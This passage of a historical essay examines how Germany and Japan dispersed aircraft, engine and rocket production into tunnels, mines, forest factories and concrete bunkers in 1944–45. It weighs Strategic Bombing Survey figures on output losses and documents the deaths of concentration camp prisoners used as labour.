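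Between 570 and 721 prisoners died every month from December 1943 to March 1944. The total for the four months was 2,300 to 2,900, about as many as the 2,700 people V-2s later killed in the London area. If there were about 10,000 prisoners on the site, 6 or 7 percent of them died each month. Monthly deaths were lower from May 1944, after construction was finished and the managers needed precise work at machines more than speed, but prisoners continued to die. Dora became a main camp in October 1944 and was renamed Mittelbau-Dora. The Survey's investigators described conditions for the 20,000 people there as intolerable and the death rate as high.

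About 6,000 prisoners and 3,100 Germans worked on the V-weapons. The plant ran around the clock, seven days a week, and people worked an average of 70 hours a week. Prisoners died or fell too ill to work so often that managers found it difficult to maintain standards. The delicate controls in the rocket's fins had a high rejection rate, and saboteurs could ruin them by letting dust in.

The project therefore went from order to first rocket in five months under managers who could treat workers as replaceable. Officials at the time counted it a success. Speer inspected the site and sent Kammler an effusive letter of thanks, and the project became the model for those of 1944. *Economics of Nazi Tunnels* (Shepherd, 2010) quotes Speer's more sceptical memoirs, in which he wrote that concrete could not defeat bombers and argued for building fighters instead. He may have held both views, but of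 these two sources only the letter dates from the time.

### Junkers in the northern tunnels

The air force had been looking for underground space since September 1943, with much less success than the army's rocket programme. Speer did not yet control aircraft production and saw little reason to give the industry his builders. Several agencies searched for caves and mines separately, and Shepherd writes that rival teams often inspected the same site without knowing about each other. A single staff took charge only on 21 February 1944, and three days later it had a list of 103 projects.

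Junkers got the other half of the Nordhausen tunnels. It moved in production of the Jumo 213, its newest piston engine, and of the Jumo 004, the jet engine for the Me 262 fighter. The company told the Survey that the move had set production back by three months. It is unclear whether that means three months of lost output or deliveries three months late, which are different amounts for a plant that was still expanding.

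The production record roughly supports the company's figure. Junkers' engine output dropped sharply after August 1944, when the firm stopped making an older model, the Jumo 211, and moved production of the jet engine. By December its total engine output was the highest ever, so recovery took about four months. Production of the jet engine would have started slowly anywhere. The engine was not ready for line production until June 1944, and Messerschmitt, which built the Me 262, did not receive it in volume until October. Junkers made about 6,000 of the jet engines by the end of the war.

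Junkers also had a good site. Gilbert reports that the tunnels had four level entrances and tolerable temperature and humidity, and that the rock, anhydrite, neither corroded the machines nor gave off much dust. Metal ducts carried forced air, heated or cooled as needed, to every tunnel. The plant depended on the outside mainly for electricity, which came from two stations about ten miles away. The Survey thought that destroying the stations would have interrupted production for a while, but the Allies never tried to do so.

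### BMW's journey to Alsace and back

BMW's main engine plant, at Allach on the edge of Munich, made the BMW 801 engine for the FW 190 fighter. In March 1944 the company and the government decided to move it to a railway tunnel at Markirch in Alsace, near Strasbourg. Machines began to leave in June, the month of the Normandy landings, and the last arrived in September. By then the Allied armies were approaching, and BMW abandoned the tunnel before producing anything significant there. It took the machines back to scattered sites around Munich and finished setting them up in November.

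Markirch looked sensible in March, when the danger came from the air, because its tunnel was safe from bombers. But the tunnel was in Alsace, in the path of any army invading from the west. Soviet planners had faced the same problem in 1941, when a factory that had not moved far enough might have to move again.

The Survey's monthly engine table can be used to estimate the lost output. The columns are misaligned in the online transcription, but two series can still be identified because their monthly figures add up exactly to the printed wartime totals of 17,531 engines for Allach and 31,033 for Genshagen, the main Daimler-Benz plant.

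| 1944 | BMW, Allach | Daimler-Benz, Genshagen |
|---|---|---|
| January | 625 | 806 |
| February | 641 | 1,002 |
| March | 850 | 1,050 |
| April | 926 | 1,202 |
| May | 1,000 | 1,211 |
| June | 620 | 1,202 |
| July | 445 | 1,200 |
| August | 543 | 450 |
| September | 710 | 700 |
| October | 325 | 410 |
| November | 310 | 602 |
| December | 526 | 700 |

If Allach had kept making 1,000 engines a month from June to December, it would have built about 3,500 more than it did. Measured against the March to May average, the shortfall is 3,000. Both figures fit the Survey's statement that the losses reached several thousand. The two earlier raids that the Survey could assess, in March and December 1943, reduced output by about 400 and 200 engines, so the round trip reduced it by at least five times as much as both raids together.

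Not all of this was due to the move. Bombers hit Allach hard in May 1944, and the Survey's analysts could not separate the effects of that raid from those of dispersal. By the autumn the railways were also failing. But output was recovering by September and then more than halved, which suggests that moving back reduced it about as much as moving out. Against the 1,000-engine baseline, the shortfall was about 1,700 engines from June to September and 1,800 from October to December. In December output was only 53 percent of the May figure.

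Allach delivered 710 engines in the month when the move was supposedly complete, although the tunnel had made almost none. Some production must have stayed in Munich, or workers must have been assembling engines from stored parts. Without that overlap, the losses would have been greater.

The industry tried to keep a month's supply of engines in reserve, but the BMW 801 was often short even before the move. By contrast, there were probably always enough of the Daimler-Benz engines used in the Me 109 in store to cover an ordinary raid. The shift to single-engine fighters hid some of the damage, because Germany needed fewer engines for each aircraft.

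### Daimler-Benz in the gypsum mine

Shepherd writes that Daimler-Benz executives were very reluctant to disperse until April 1943, when bombers hit their Mannheim plant. The raid did little to stop production, but it changed their minds. The order to go underground came a year later, in the spring of 1944. It sent the machine shop of the Genshagen works, south of Berlin, to a gypsum mine at Neckarelz near Heidelberg, under the code name Goldfisch. Workers in the mine were to make crankshafts, cylinder heads and connecting rods, and Genshagen was to go on assembling the engines.

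Planners expected to use about 500,000 square feet, with 2,500 machine tools and 7,000 workers. A special SS organisation prepared the mine, with up to 3,000 concentration camp prisoners on site. The entrance was about 100 feet up a hillside, at the end of a primitive road. Builders had to level the floor, install ventilation and wiring, and then cut a second entrance because the first was too small for the traffic. They finished the goods lift only at the beginning of 1945 and the kitchen for hot meals in January. They never finished the barracks, the pumping station or the storage sheds, and never started the underground power station.

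Damp in the mine harmed the machine tools. To dry the air, managers left the tunnel entrances open and blew in unheated air, and the draughts made many workers ill. In one tunnel, loose rock fell from the roof, killing workers and damaging machines. According to the Survey's report, precision work on engine parts was almost impossible in these conditions. The mine also drew its electricity from the local network, so production stopped whenever bombs damaged a power plant in the area.

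Low-level air attacks on nearby roads and railways finally made work impossible in the spring of 1945. On 23 March heavy bombers attacked the railway bridge beside the mine. They cut the power cables and damaged the main waterworks, the railway and the access road. Inside the hill only a few rocks came loose, which shows that a factory can be almost undamaged by a raid and still be unable to work.

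The managers concluded that an underground plant needed at least its own power, water, forge, foundry and assembly line, and a way to move people and goods without going to the surface. Otherwise, they told the Survey, working underground was "a hopeless undertaking". They had a motive to blame the site for their results, but the damage on 23 March supports their claims about power, water and transport.

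The parent plant at Genshagen built 700 engines in December 1944, at least four months after the machine shop left, according to the Survey's table. That was 58 percent of the 1,200 built in July, up from about a third in August (450 engines) and October (410). The Survey's text describes a stronger recovery, in which output never fell below 40 percent of its peak after a raid in July and then returned to 70 percent of its earlier rate. The two accounts may differ because the text's percentages cover only the DB 605 engine, while the table includes several models. The table's figure is the better measure of Genshagen's recovery because it covers the whole plant.

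From August to December, Genshagen made about 3,100 fewer engines than it would have at its July rate. The raid and the move both contributed, but the monthly figures don't show how much of the loss each caused. Other plants making the same engine did better, and the Survey found no serious decline in total output.

### Damp, dust and lift shafts

Smaller underground plants had the same problems, but their severity varied, even between salt mines. Büssing, which built engines under licence from Daimler-Benz, moved part of its work into a salt mine where poor ventilation let the humidity rise until the precision machines corroded. The lift shaft was too small for the larger machines, so crews took them apart, and some were damaged on the way down. Junkers assembled aircraft parts in another salt mine, at Tarthun near Magdeburg, where the ventilation was adequate, the pure salt walls absorbed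 moisture, and the managers had no complaints about the workspace. Their difficulty was moving 2,400 workers to and from the 1,600-foot level, which kept the lift busy at all hours.

Old quarries with level access were easier to convert. *Chapter Two Porta Westfalica*, a history of two converted sandstone quarries near Minden in north-western Germany, records that work on one site began on 13 March 1944 and that the first 54,000 square feet were ready on 30 May, a day ahead of schedule. Ambi-Budd, a Berlin maker of airframe parts, began moving in on 1 June. It was due to start production in mid-July, but at the end of the month it had still not quite finished installing its machines. After August the government gave the space to a lubricating oil company, and the installation work was wasted.

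The builders finished the neighbouring quarry in September 1944, and workers set up an exact copy of the Philips radio valve factory at Eindhoven in the Netherlands, down to the inspection benches. The plant was meant to make 12,000 valves a day, but production began only in February 1945, eleven months after work on the site started, and it made about 7,000 usable valves in all. Dust and sabotage ruined many others. Most of the 1,200 to 1,400 workers were young Jewish women from concentration camps.

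Böhme, a ball-bearing firm across the river, started production much faster. The government offered it a finished four-storey space in July 1944, and it was producing by September. Its headquarters were in nearby Minden, which supplied the casings, so only the last stages of the work had to be done in the tunnel, by about 150 people. The difference between two months and eleven seems to come mostly from how much of the production process had to work underground before the first good item came out.

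Messerschmitt planned to build the Me 262 in the largest underground aircraft plant, in converted mines at Kahla and Kamsdorf, near Weimar, and to reach 1,000 aircraft a month by the end of 1945. Workers had installed all the tools and were to start in March 1945, but the war ended before production had properly begun, so the plant was never tested.

### How much space Germany finished

The Fighter Staff's plans in March 1944 called for 2.2 million square metres of underground floor space, according to Brückler. The SS was to provide more than a third of it through 20 large projects under Kammler. Ten of them, including Markirch and the Neckar mine, adapted existing tunnels, mines and caves with a total area of 240,000 square metres. The other ten were mostly new tunnels, and their target rose from about 500,000 to 980,000 square metres as the government added sites.

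Kammler's builders were supposed to finish the existing spaces by the end of May 1944 and the new tunnels by the end of the year. They completed most of the existing spaces by late summer, about three months behind schedule. Some of the new tunnels were never fit to use, because the plans were too large and the ground was often difficult. At the end of January 1945 the finished area was just under 200,000 square metres.

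That is about 16 percent of the 1.22 million square metres that the SS projects were eventually meant to provide. It is 9 percent of the original national plan, but this comparison is probably too harsh, since the plan included work by other builders whose results the figure may leave out. Neither of Kammler's lists includes the Nordhausen tunnels, whose 110,000 square metres would bring the finished total to about 300,000.

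In October 1944 German airframe firms were using almost 42 million square feet (3.9 million square metres) of floor space. The underground space the SS had finished by January equalled 5 percent of that, or about 8 percent with Nordhausen included, and engine, rocket and bearing production also needed it. There was enough room underground for firms' most valuable work, but not for the whole industry.

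Digging new tunnels was much harder than adapting existing spaces, and it took more prisoners. The ten projects in existing spaces had 17,000 prisoners at their peak, 3,500 of them women, or one prisoner for every 14 square metres planned. The new tunnels had almost 48,000 and produced little usable space. The historian Marc Buggeln, whose work Brückler draws on, estimates that 80,000 to 90,000 people passed through the 20 projects in all, including those who replaced prisoners who had died or become too ill to work. Brückler found that the SS could assign prisoners without consulting the office that normally allocated camp labour, which is one reason Kammler's sites got workers when others did not.

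Estimates of the share of camp prisoners doing this work vary with what they count. Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern's *The Jägerstab* puts it at more than a third of all prisoners fit for work, counting the relocation of the whole aircraft industry, including the concrete bunkers. Buggeln's figure is about one in ten of all prisoners at the end of 1944. It counts only Kammler's projects, and the total includes the many prisoners whom this kind of labour had already left unfit for work.

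## German forest factories and concrete bunkers

A German aircraft firm that could not get an old mine or tunnel had to build its own protected space. It could hide light buildings in a forest, or shield a new plant with rock or several metres of concrete. Messerschmitt tried both for the Me 262 jet fighter. By the end of the war, several of its forest plants were operating, but none of the concrete bunkers meant for its jets was finished.

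### Gauting and Kematen

The best figures on the difference come from Messerschmitt officials, who compared a forest factory at Gauting with an underground plant at Kematen for the US Strategic Bombing Survey after the war. The last two rows of the table are calculations from their figures.

| | Gauting (forest) | Kematen (underground) |
|---|---|---|
| Productive space, planned | 60,000 sq ft | 45,000 sq ft |
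| Productive space, actual | 60,000 sq ft | 27,000 sq ft |
| Other space, planned | 100,000 sq ft | 41,600 sq ft |
| Other space, actual | 100,000 sq ft | 0 |
| Construction time, planned | 2 months | 8 months |
| Construction time, actual | 2 months | 10 months, still unfinished |
| Cost | RM 700,000 | RM 4,076,000 |
| Production workers | 1,200 | 729 |
| Time lost to raids each month | 50 hours | None |
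| Productive space added per month | 30,000 sq ft | 2,700 sq ft |
| Cost per productive sq ft | RM 12 | RM 151 |

The builders at Gauting worked eleven times as fast as those at Kematen, at one-thirteenth of the cost per square foot. The cost difference may be overstated, because the RM 4,076,000 for Kematen could be either the money already spent or the price of the complete plant. If it was the price of the complete plant, with 45,000 square feet of planned productive space, Kematen would have cost RM 91 a square foot, still nearly eight times as much as Gauting.

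Kematen's workers lost no time to raids. Aircraft plants worked a 72-hour week in 1944, or about 312 hours a month per person, so the 50 hours lost at Gauting were 16 percent of working time. Gauting's 1,200 workers would then have done as much work as about 1,010 people working without interruption, still well above Kematen's 729.

The forest plant's head start mattered even more. If a firm started building a forest plant and an underground plant of the same size on the same day, the forest plant would open after two months and run at 84 percent of the full rate. The underground plant would open after ten months and run at the full rate. Its total output would catch up 52 months after construction began, or after more than three years if it had opened in the planned eight months. Germany surrendered 14 months after the Fighter Staff started work, well before the underground plant could have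 caught up.

This calculation assumes that no bomb hits the forest plant. A wooden factory burns easily, and a raid would also destroy jigs and kill workers. But Messerschmitt could have built Gauting almost six times for the price of Kematen.

The officials compared only one pair of plants, and Messerschmitt had already decided that forest factories were the quickest way to escape the bombers. The location of the forest plant is also uncertain. The Survey lists Gauting among sites near Augsburg, but Falkeeins' *Waldwerke* (2010), a hobby blog post on these factories, uses the name Gauting for a plant at Hagelstadt, near Regensburg, and says Messerschmitt's site names were mostly meant to mislead.

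### Horgau

The Bombing Survey described the plant at Horgau, about seven miles west of Augsburg, as typical of Messerschmitt's forest factories. It had 21 wooden buildings, seven of them barracks, with about 25,000 square feet of floor space in all. The wing shop, 300 feet long and 50 feet wide, took up three-fifths of that. The Survey reported that 845 people worked there in two shifts, assembling wing panels and nose and tail sections for the Me 262. Another forest plant nearby did the final assembly, and pilots used the Autobahn beside it for test flights.

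*“Blechschmiede” Horgau* (Mahnkopf and Ried, eds., 2010), a local history drawn from archives and interviews, gives the best account of how the site worked. Builders laid concrete floors only under the machines and used clay elsewhere. They hung the power and compressed-air lines from tree trunks and left some trees growing through the roofs. The site had a railway station and the motorway close by, a connection to the high-voltage grid, wells for water and a stream for waste. Because the trees hid the buildings, they could stand closer together than at the industry's pre-war plants, so parts had less far to travel.

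But Horgau took longer to build than Gauting and was less productive than the Survey's description suggests. According to American military reports, 80 workers, only ten of them skilled, built it between 15 September 1944 and 1 March 1945. Severe cold sometimes stopped work in January and February. On 8 March the site was 75 percent complete and had cost about RM 400,000.

That is about 4,500 square feet a month, much closer to Kematen's pace than to Gauting's. The cost was RM 16 per square foot of total floor space, compared with RM 4.40 at Gauting and RM 151 at Kematen. Forest plants therefore seem to have been generally cheap to build, but not generally fast. Gauting may have taken only two months because it had a bigger crew or better weather, but the officials' figures don't cover either.

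Messerschmitt planned to make 250 wings a month at Horgau, but Mahnkopf and Ried cite one record that the plant never delivered a finished wing. They also think the workforce figure was probably a target. They do document that 307 half-starved prisoners from the Bergen-Belsen concentration camp arrived in early March 1945 and worked at the plant for a month.

Other forest plants opened early enough to contribute to production. Me 262 assembly began in the woods near Leipheim, between Augsburg and Ulm, in April 1944, about a month after the Fighter Staff was formed. Assembly began at the Stauffen forest plant near Regensburg in October, according to Battenberg Gietl's *Messerschmitt Giganten*.

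### Why the bombers did not find them

The Survey considered forest factories in many ways the most successful form of German dispersal, and reported that the Allies never discovered the exact location of any of them. At Horgau the builders painted the roofs green, the treetops met overhead, and the access roads to the motorway were easy to hide. American ground troops were surprised to find the plants in 1945.

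Finished aircraft were harder to hide, because they had to leave the trees to fly. Allied photo interpreters noticed the Germans using the motorway as a runway, and fighter pilots destroyed many Me 262s standing half-hidden beside it. Even with that clue, the Allies did not attack the nearby workshops.

One source, the blog Falkeeins, contradicts this. It says that a raid on 18 November 1944 slightly damaged Kuno I, the forest plant near Leipheim, and that Messerschmitt then set up a second plant to the south. Even a hit would not prove that anyone had located the factory, since the bombers could have been aiming at Leipheim airfield. The blog is also unreliable on output. It says Kuno finished five jets a day from late April 1944, but Messerschmitt did not receive jet engines in volume until October.

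Hiding the factories made transport more awkward. Around Regensburg, crews drove finished fuselages without wings by lorry at night to an airfield, where other workers attached the wings. Fuselages from another site apparently went through the middle of Cham to reach the railway. The forest plants therefore depended on roads and railways as much as the other dispersed workshops.

### The bunkers at Kaufering and Mühldorf

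The Fighter Staff also wanted six enormous concrete factories, each able to build a whole type of aircraft under one roof. Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern's *Underground relocations and workplaces* gives their planned output as about 300 aircraft a month each, while Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte's *Außenlager der Bunkerbauprojekte* gives 3,000 a month for all six. The schedule was unrealistic. According to Shepherd, planners expected to complete six bunker systems every seven months.

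The Survey attributed the bunkers to trouble with dispersed and underground plants. That cannot be the whole reason, because crews started clearing the first site in May 1944, when most firms had barely finished dispersing. Three of the six bunkers were to stand near Kaufering, west of the town of Landsberg, and a fourth near Mühldorf, east of Munich. Each was to be 400 metres long and about 85 metres wide, with roughly 100,000 square metres (1.1 million square feet) of production space.

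The designer was Franz Dischinger, whom Bankel (2009), in *A German War Plant from 1944/45*, ranks among the most innovative civil engineers of his time. His method avoided most of the timber moulds normally needed for a concrete arch. Workers built a small railway tunnel along the length of the site. They dug trenches on both sides for the abutments, the massive footings of the arch, and heaped the gravel over the tunnel in the shape of the vault. Then they laid steel reinforcement over the heap and poured the concrete.

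Once the concrete had set, workers dug the gravel out from below, loaded it onto wagons in the tunnel and moved it forward to shape the next segment. Other crews could then start on the floors inside the finished part while work on the roof continued ahead of them.

The method worked only on suitable ground. Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern's *Diana II* records that the builders had to choose a new site for one bunker because the gravel at the first was unsuitable for concrete. Work on that bunker and its neighbour, Walnuss II, stopped around the end of 1944.

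The third Kaufering bunker, Weingut II, got furthest. The construction firms had experience of huge concrete works from the coastal defences in France, and had brought their equipment from there by train in April 1944. Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern's *Weingut II* dates the first completed roof segment to 10 October, five months after clearing began. By 21 April 1945 the builders had completed 233 metres, according to *Weingut II Memorial Site*, a brochure by the German armed forces (Bundeswehr), which now look after the bunker.

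That length was 58 percent of the original 400 metres and 78 percent of the 300 metres to which planners had cut the design after deciding to make the jet engines elsewhere. Estimates of progress differ partly for this reason. The Survey put both Weingut II and the Mühldorf bunker at about half complete, whereas Landsberg-Kaufering erinnern gives 70 percent for Weingut II. A figure based on the roof alone overstates progress, because much of the interior was still missing.

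If the first segment was 33 metres long, like those at Mühldorf, the crews added the other 200 metres in just over six months. At that pace they would have finished a 300-metre roof in late June 1945 and a 400-metre one in late September. They would still have had to build end walls five metres thick and finish the floors. Steel and cement were already short, so these dates are probably optimistic. Messerschmitt began moving machines in before the building was complete.

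It is also unclear how well the finished part would have withstood a raid. The Survey reported that the roofs were to be 20 to 30 feet thick, but the Bundeswehr says the arch at Weingut II was three metres (10 feet) thick.

The Mühldorf bunker reached almost the same stage. Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte's *Außenlager bei Mühldorf* records seven finished segments, or 231 metres of roof, and work on the interior had only just started in April 1945.

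### The deaths at the bunker sites

Concentration camp prisoners, most of them Jews from Hungary and Lithuania, did much of the building. They carried cement, laid track, moved earth and bent steel. At Kaufering most lived in huts dug into the ground, where rainwater sometimes rose over the sleeping boards. Abba Naor, a survivor, remembered walking nine kilometres back to camp through the snow after a twelve-hour shift. Some prisoners fell to their deaths from the slippery concrete, and survivors reported that several dozen fell into wet concrete.

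The Bundeswehr counts about 23,000 prisoners in the Kaufering camps between June 1944 and April 1945. SS records list 6,334 deaths there, more than a quarter of that number. The SS sent another 2,700 people it judged unfit for work to Auschwitz and Bergen-Belsen. Haus der Bayerischen Geschichte estimates 30,000 prisoners and well over 10,000 deaths. At Mühldorf more than 3,000 of about 8,300 prisoners died, and 5,000 prisoners of war and civilian forced labourers also worked there.

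The brochure quotes Oswald Pohl, head of the SS economic office, on using up the prisoners' capacity for work "exhaustively", which was to happen within three months. At least 9,300 people died at the two complexes, and neither bunker was completed. The builders controlled thousands of people whom they were willing to work to death, but they still could not make up for the size of the project and the lack of steel and cement.

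### Kahla and the limits of hiding

Builders working in rock also ran out of time. The Me 262 plant at Kahla was not due to start until March 1945. The Survey reported that all its tools were in place by then, but Walpersberg, a website about the hill that housed the plant, describes crews still blasting tunnels and building halls as assembly began. Output remained fragmentary, though a few jets took off from there.

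Kematen and Kahla do not represent every new tunnel. Thousands of prisoners also built an underground Me 262 plant at St. Georgen an der Gusen in Austria, which the historian Bertrand Perz has studied. But wooden buildings had a clear advantage given how little time Germany had left. Horgau's builders needed only simple materials and a small crew, and production could start when the plant was three-quarters finished. A bunker needed huge quantities of scarce steel and cement, and bombs could reach the machines inside until crews closed its ends.

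But the forest plants were too small to replace the bunkers. According to the Survey, Messerschmitt had more than a dozen forest plants. Twelve plants of Horgau's size would have had 300,000 square feet of floor space in total, and twelve of Gauting's size 1.9 million. These totals are between 1 and 5 percent of the floor space German airframe firms were using in October 1944. One bunker as originally planned would have had as much productive space as 18 plants of Gauting's size.

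The forest plants also did only the lighter work. Their crews riveted wings, joined fuselages and fitted engines, but the engines came from the Nordhausen tunnels.

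## Japan's dispersal of aircraft production, 1944–1945

The Japanese government ordered a general dispersal of its factories on 23 February 1945, three months after American bombers began attacking its main aircraft plants. By July airframe output had fallen to 40 percent of its 1944 peak and engine output to 25 percent. Germany had roughly doubled its aircraft output while dispersing, but Japan started later, had fewer materials and had barely begun building its dispersal sites.

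### Why the order came so late

The clearest warning came in July 1944, when American forces captured Saipan, from which B-29 bombers could reach Japan. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946), well-informed Japanese officials knew what bombing had done to Germany and expected the same in Japan. But they had less influence than the army, which was sure it could defeat an invasion. Japanese forces in the Pacific also wanted every aircraft immediately, and moving the factories would have cut deliveries.

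The decision to disperse came about seven and a half months after the loss of Saipan and three months after the first B-29 raid on the Tokyo area. Some preparations started earlier. Meiji University's *本土決戦準備年表*, a chronology of preparations for the defence of the home islands, records a cabinet decision on underground construction units days after Saipan fell.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 July 1944 | The cabinet approves emergency units for underground construction |
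| October 1944 | Kawanishi, a maker of naval aircraft, begins dispersing its main plant, by its own account |
| 24 November 1944 | 111 B-29s raid Tokyo, aiming at Nakajima's Musashi engine works |
| 23 February 1945 | The government adopts its outline for the urgent dispersal of factories |
| 6 March 1945 | An army plan calls for moves to nearby sites first, and for mainly underground aircraft production by July |
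| 4 April 1945 | The Munitions Ministry orders Nakajima's Mitaka research institute to move |

The Bombing Survey found that Japan kept 97 percent of its stocks of guns, shells and other military supplies in dispersed or underground depots, out of the bombers' reach. Unlike factories, these supplies could be moved without reducing output.

### The earthquake and the first raids on Nagoya

Many of the aircraft plants were around Nagoya, in central Japan. On 7 December 1944 an earthquake of magnitude 7.9 struck the region and killed 1,223 people. *Tonankai and Mikawa Earthquakes in the Final Stage of WW II* (Tsuchida, 2016) traces the response through the papers of the Munitions Ministry's regional office. Two days after the earthquake, the minister told the office to put aircraft output first and to restore damaged plants on site as far as possible.

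On 13 December B-29s attacked Mitsubishi's engine works in Nagoya and destroyed or damaged about 40 buildings. The next morning General Okada, the head of the regional office, said on the radio that much of the works had already been dispersed. He admitted he could have wished for a little more dispersal, but insisted that putting output first had been right. Bombers hit Mitsubishi's airframe works on 18 December.

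The plants that collapsed worst in the earthquake were old spinning mills. Their brick walls had no steel reinforcement, and managers had removed partitions and pillars to make room for aircraft. At Nakajima's Handa works, 153 people died, 96 of them students drafted to work there. Reusing a mill saves months of building, but the conversion had made these mills more dangerous.

Mitsubishi's Dotoku plant, the only source of the army's main reconnaissance aircraft, also collapsed. A field marshal who visited on 23 December wrote in his diary that it would make two aircraft in January and would not reach 60 a month until April at the earliest. Losing four months' output at 60 a month would mean 240 fewer aircraft, less than a tenth of Japan's total output in its peak month.

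### Nakajima's move to the north-east

Nakajima employed about 250,000 people by April 1945, when the state took it over. Its Musashi works, outside Tokyo, made nearly 30 percent of Japan's aircraft engines, according to Musashino City, where it stood. After the raid of 24 November 1944, workers carried engine parts to the company's Mitaka research institute nearby, where they piled up under the stairs and in the corridors. Carrier aircraft devastated the works on 17 February 1945.

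The institute's move is unusually well documented because Minagawa, the engineer who set up one of the new sites, kept 89 wartime papers. Takayanagi's *中島飛行機三鷹研究所*, a history of the institute, combines them with interviews and American records. About 4,000 people worked at the institute developing aircraft and engines, so it was never a mass-production plant like Factory 18 or Factory 183.

In the second half of 1944, the army secretly told the institute to look for sites in the north-east. Nishimura, who led the search, recalled that one of the first towns he visited had no high-voltage line. Only the village centres had power, roads and workers, so the company took over schools, theatres, warehouses and sake breweries there. The airframe division ended up in ten places in Iwate and Akita prefectures. The design staff and their families began leaving on the night after the Tokyo fire raid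 of 10 March 1945, more than three weeks before the ministry's order.

The ministry wanted the new sites to make 100 Ki-87 high-altitude fighters a month by March 1946. They were to start with the Ki-115, a simple aircraft meant for suicide attacks. The plan called for 5,010 workers by July, three-quarters of them recruited locally, so at most a quarter would have known the job. In some places the workers who came had nothing to do. A student sent to the new headquarters spent his days playing baseball and fishing because the desks had not arrived.

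Nakajima also planned three tunnels at Yokokawame, one for a 2,000-ton press and two for heat-treatment furnaces. The contractor had about 50 labourers there in May and an average of 272 a day by early July. Minagawa reported on 28 June that the tunnels were 30 percent complete. Work had just stopped for about three days because the dynamite had run out, and nails, power cable, lamp fuel and lorries were also short. On 13 July his superiors told him to finish in September instead of December, and to plan for three times the space.

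Minagawa replied that December was the realistic date, or November if food and materials arrived. He had planned two twelve-hour shifts, but the labourers could manage only seven hours on their rations. Many were Koreans, whom the contractor housed in farm sheds. Minagawa's request for more rice, written at the time, is better evidence of how they were fed than a villager's memory, decades later, that their food had been ordinary.

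Hiding the site slowed the work further. The builders gave up a lorry road along the foot of the hill because aircraft might see it, and used a track for handcarts instead. The tunnels were only half dug when the war ended.

At Hanamaki, workers began the first Ki-115 in a school in April and finished it around July. The fuselage didn't fit through the door, so they had to break open the entrance to get it out. First output therefore took about three months, much the same as at Factory 183 in the Urals. But Factory 183 quickly went on to build more tanks, while Nakajima's sites finished about three aircraft, using parts made elsewhere, and never made their own parts.

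According to American records, nine of the ten sites were between 20 and 70 percent complete in July. The division officially moved its headquarters north on 10 August, five days before Japan announced its surrender. Carrier aircraft had attacked several of the new sites by then.

### Kawanishi's 32 sites

Kawanishi, which made about 3 percent of Japan's aircraft, better shows what dispersal did to a working manufacturer. Its four plants in the Osaka–Kobe area built fighters and flying boats for the navy. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Kawanishi Aircraft Co* (1947), the company had dispersed or planned to disperse to 32 main sites by the end of the war, and the programme was about half complete. The sites included tunnels, schools, department-store basements, wool mills and the space under elevated railways. Naval construction units did much of the digging and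 building.

The real move probably began later than October 1944. The Bombing Survey also reports that the programme at Naruo, the largest plant, got under way in February 1945, and that the company began setting up two of its assembly sites in April. Most of Naruo's machine tools left only after the first direct raid, on 9 June. Work had not started at three of its eight sites when the war ended.

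Company officials estimated that dispersal had reduced total output by 20 percent. At Naruo they put the loss in May 1945 at 30 to 40 percent, "due solely to dispersion". No bombs had yet hit the plant, so this is one of the few cases where the effects of moving can be separated from direct damage. But the Naruo estimate is probably too high, because it seems to rest on a gap between 190 planned aircraft and 120, and the plant had averaged only about 50 fighters a month over the last year and a half of the war. Delayed deliveries of hydraulic parts and instruments from Tokyo had also been holding up finished aircraft since late 1944.

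Transport was the main bottleneck. The railways could not cope with every kind of factory moving at the same time, and there were too few lorries to help. When Kawanishi closed a workshop to move it, the company often could not buy the parts it had made there from subcontractors, because they were moving too. Workers were slow to follow their machines to places without housing or food, especially those with families to bring.

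According to the Bombing Survey's summary report, Japanese industry had little under-used plant. Naruo seems to be an exception, as it worked a single shift except in July and August 1944, when the government ordered a night shift. Only about 400 men, 2 percent of the plant's production workers, worked that night shift. Naruo had the floor space and machines to make more, but not without more workers and parts.

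### How far output fell

The national figures come from the Bombing Survey, except the average for April 1944 to January 1945, which Tsuchida quotes from a report by the official in charge of aircraft production. The July 1945 figure is 40 percent of the peak.

| Period | Aircraft made per month | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1942 | 700 | 27% |
| April 1944 to January 1945, average | c. 2,200 | 86% |
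| September 1944 (peak) | 2,572 | 100% |
| July 1945 | c. 1,030 | 40% |

The government's targets were far above these figures. It first wanted 40,000 aircraft in the year to March 1945, then cut the target to 30,000, blaming shortages of steel and aluminium, the earthquake and the raids. Factories had made 22,000 by the end of January, so to meet the lower target they would have had to make 4,000 a month in February and March, over 50 percent more than in any earlier month.

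If output had fallen by the same number of aircraft each month from September to July, the industry would have made about 8,500 fewer than at its peak rate, or just over three months' production at that rate. The actual decline was surely less even, so this is a rough estimate.

Engine output fell further than airframe output, and by July there were too few engines for the airframes the factories were still making. Steadier airframe production would therefore not have given the air forces many more usable aircraft.

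### Steel, bombs, dispersal and the earthquake

Engine production started to fall in mid-1944, before any serious bombing, because the blockade had cut off the cobalt, nickel and chrome needed for special steels. Airframe makers could switch to other materials more easily. Kawanishi replaced nickel steels with progressively poorer grades from the autumn of 1943, ending with low-grade carbon steel. By November 1944 war production as a whole had begun to fall, including engines, which had the highest priority.

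The early raids damaged Japanese aircraft production largely by prompting plants to move. American bombers from the Marianas dropped only 7,180 tons on Japan before 9 March 1945, almost all of it aimed at aircraft plants, and less than 10 percent landed in the target areas. But persistent raids on the main engine plants convinced the Japanese that those plants would inevitably be destroyed. The Bombing Survey describes the dispersal that followed as "wholesale and hasty". The tunnels, buildings, roads, rail spurs and power connections were not ready, and the decline in engine output "became precipitous".

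The Survey found that in July 1945 the effects of dispersal were still the main limit on airframe production, made worse by raids that destroyed plants before they had finished moving. Engine makers were also short of special steels, but bomb damage and unfinished new plants kept them from using even the small stocks they had.

The Survey estimated that damage and dispersal together had removed 60 percent of airframe capacity and 75 percent of engine capacity, but did not estimate how much each contributed. Output fell by the same percentages from its 1944 peak. Either plant capacity limited output in both industries, or the Survey inferred the lost capacity from the lost output, in which case the capacity figures are not independent evidence.

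The Survey also thought that the blockade alone would have cut war production by 40 to 50 percent by August 1945. If the same percentages applied to aircraft, the blockade would account for roughly 1,030 to 1,290 of the 1,540 aircraft a month lost since the peak, leaving 250 to 510 for everything else. Kawanishi's estimate of a 20 percent loss from dispersal, applied to the whole industry, gives about 510, which matches the top of that range, though probably by coincidence. Kawanishi was a small firm that made no engines, and its managers had reason to blame a government programme.

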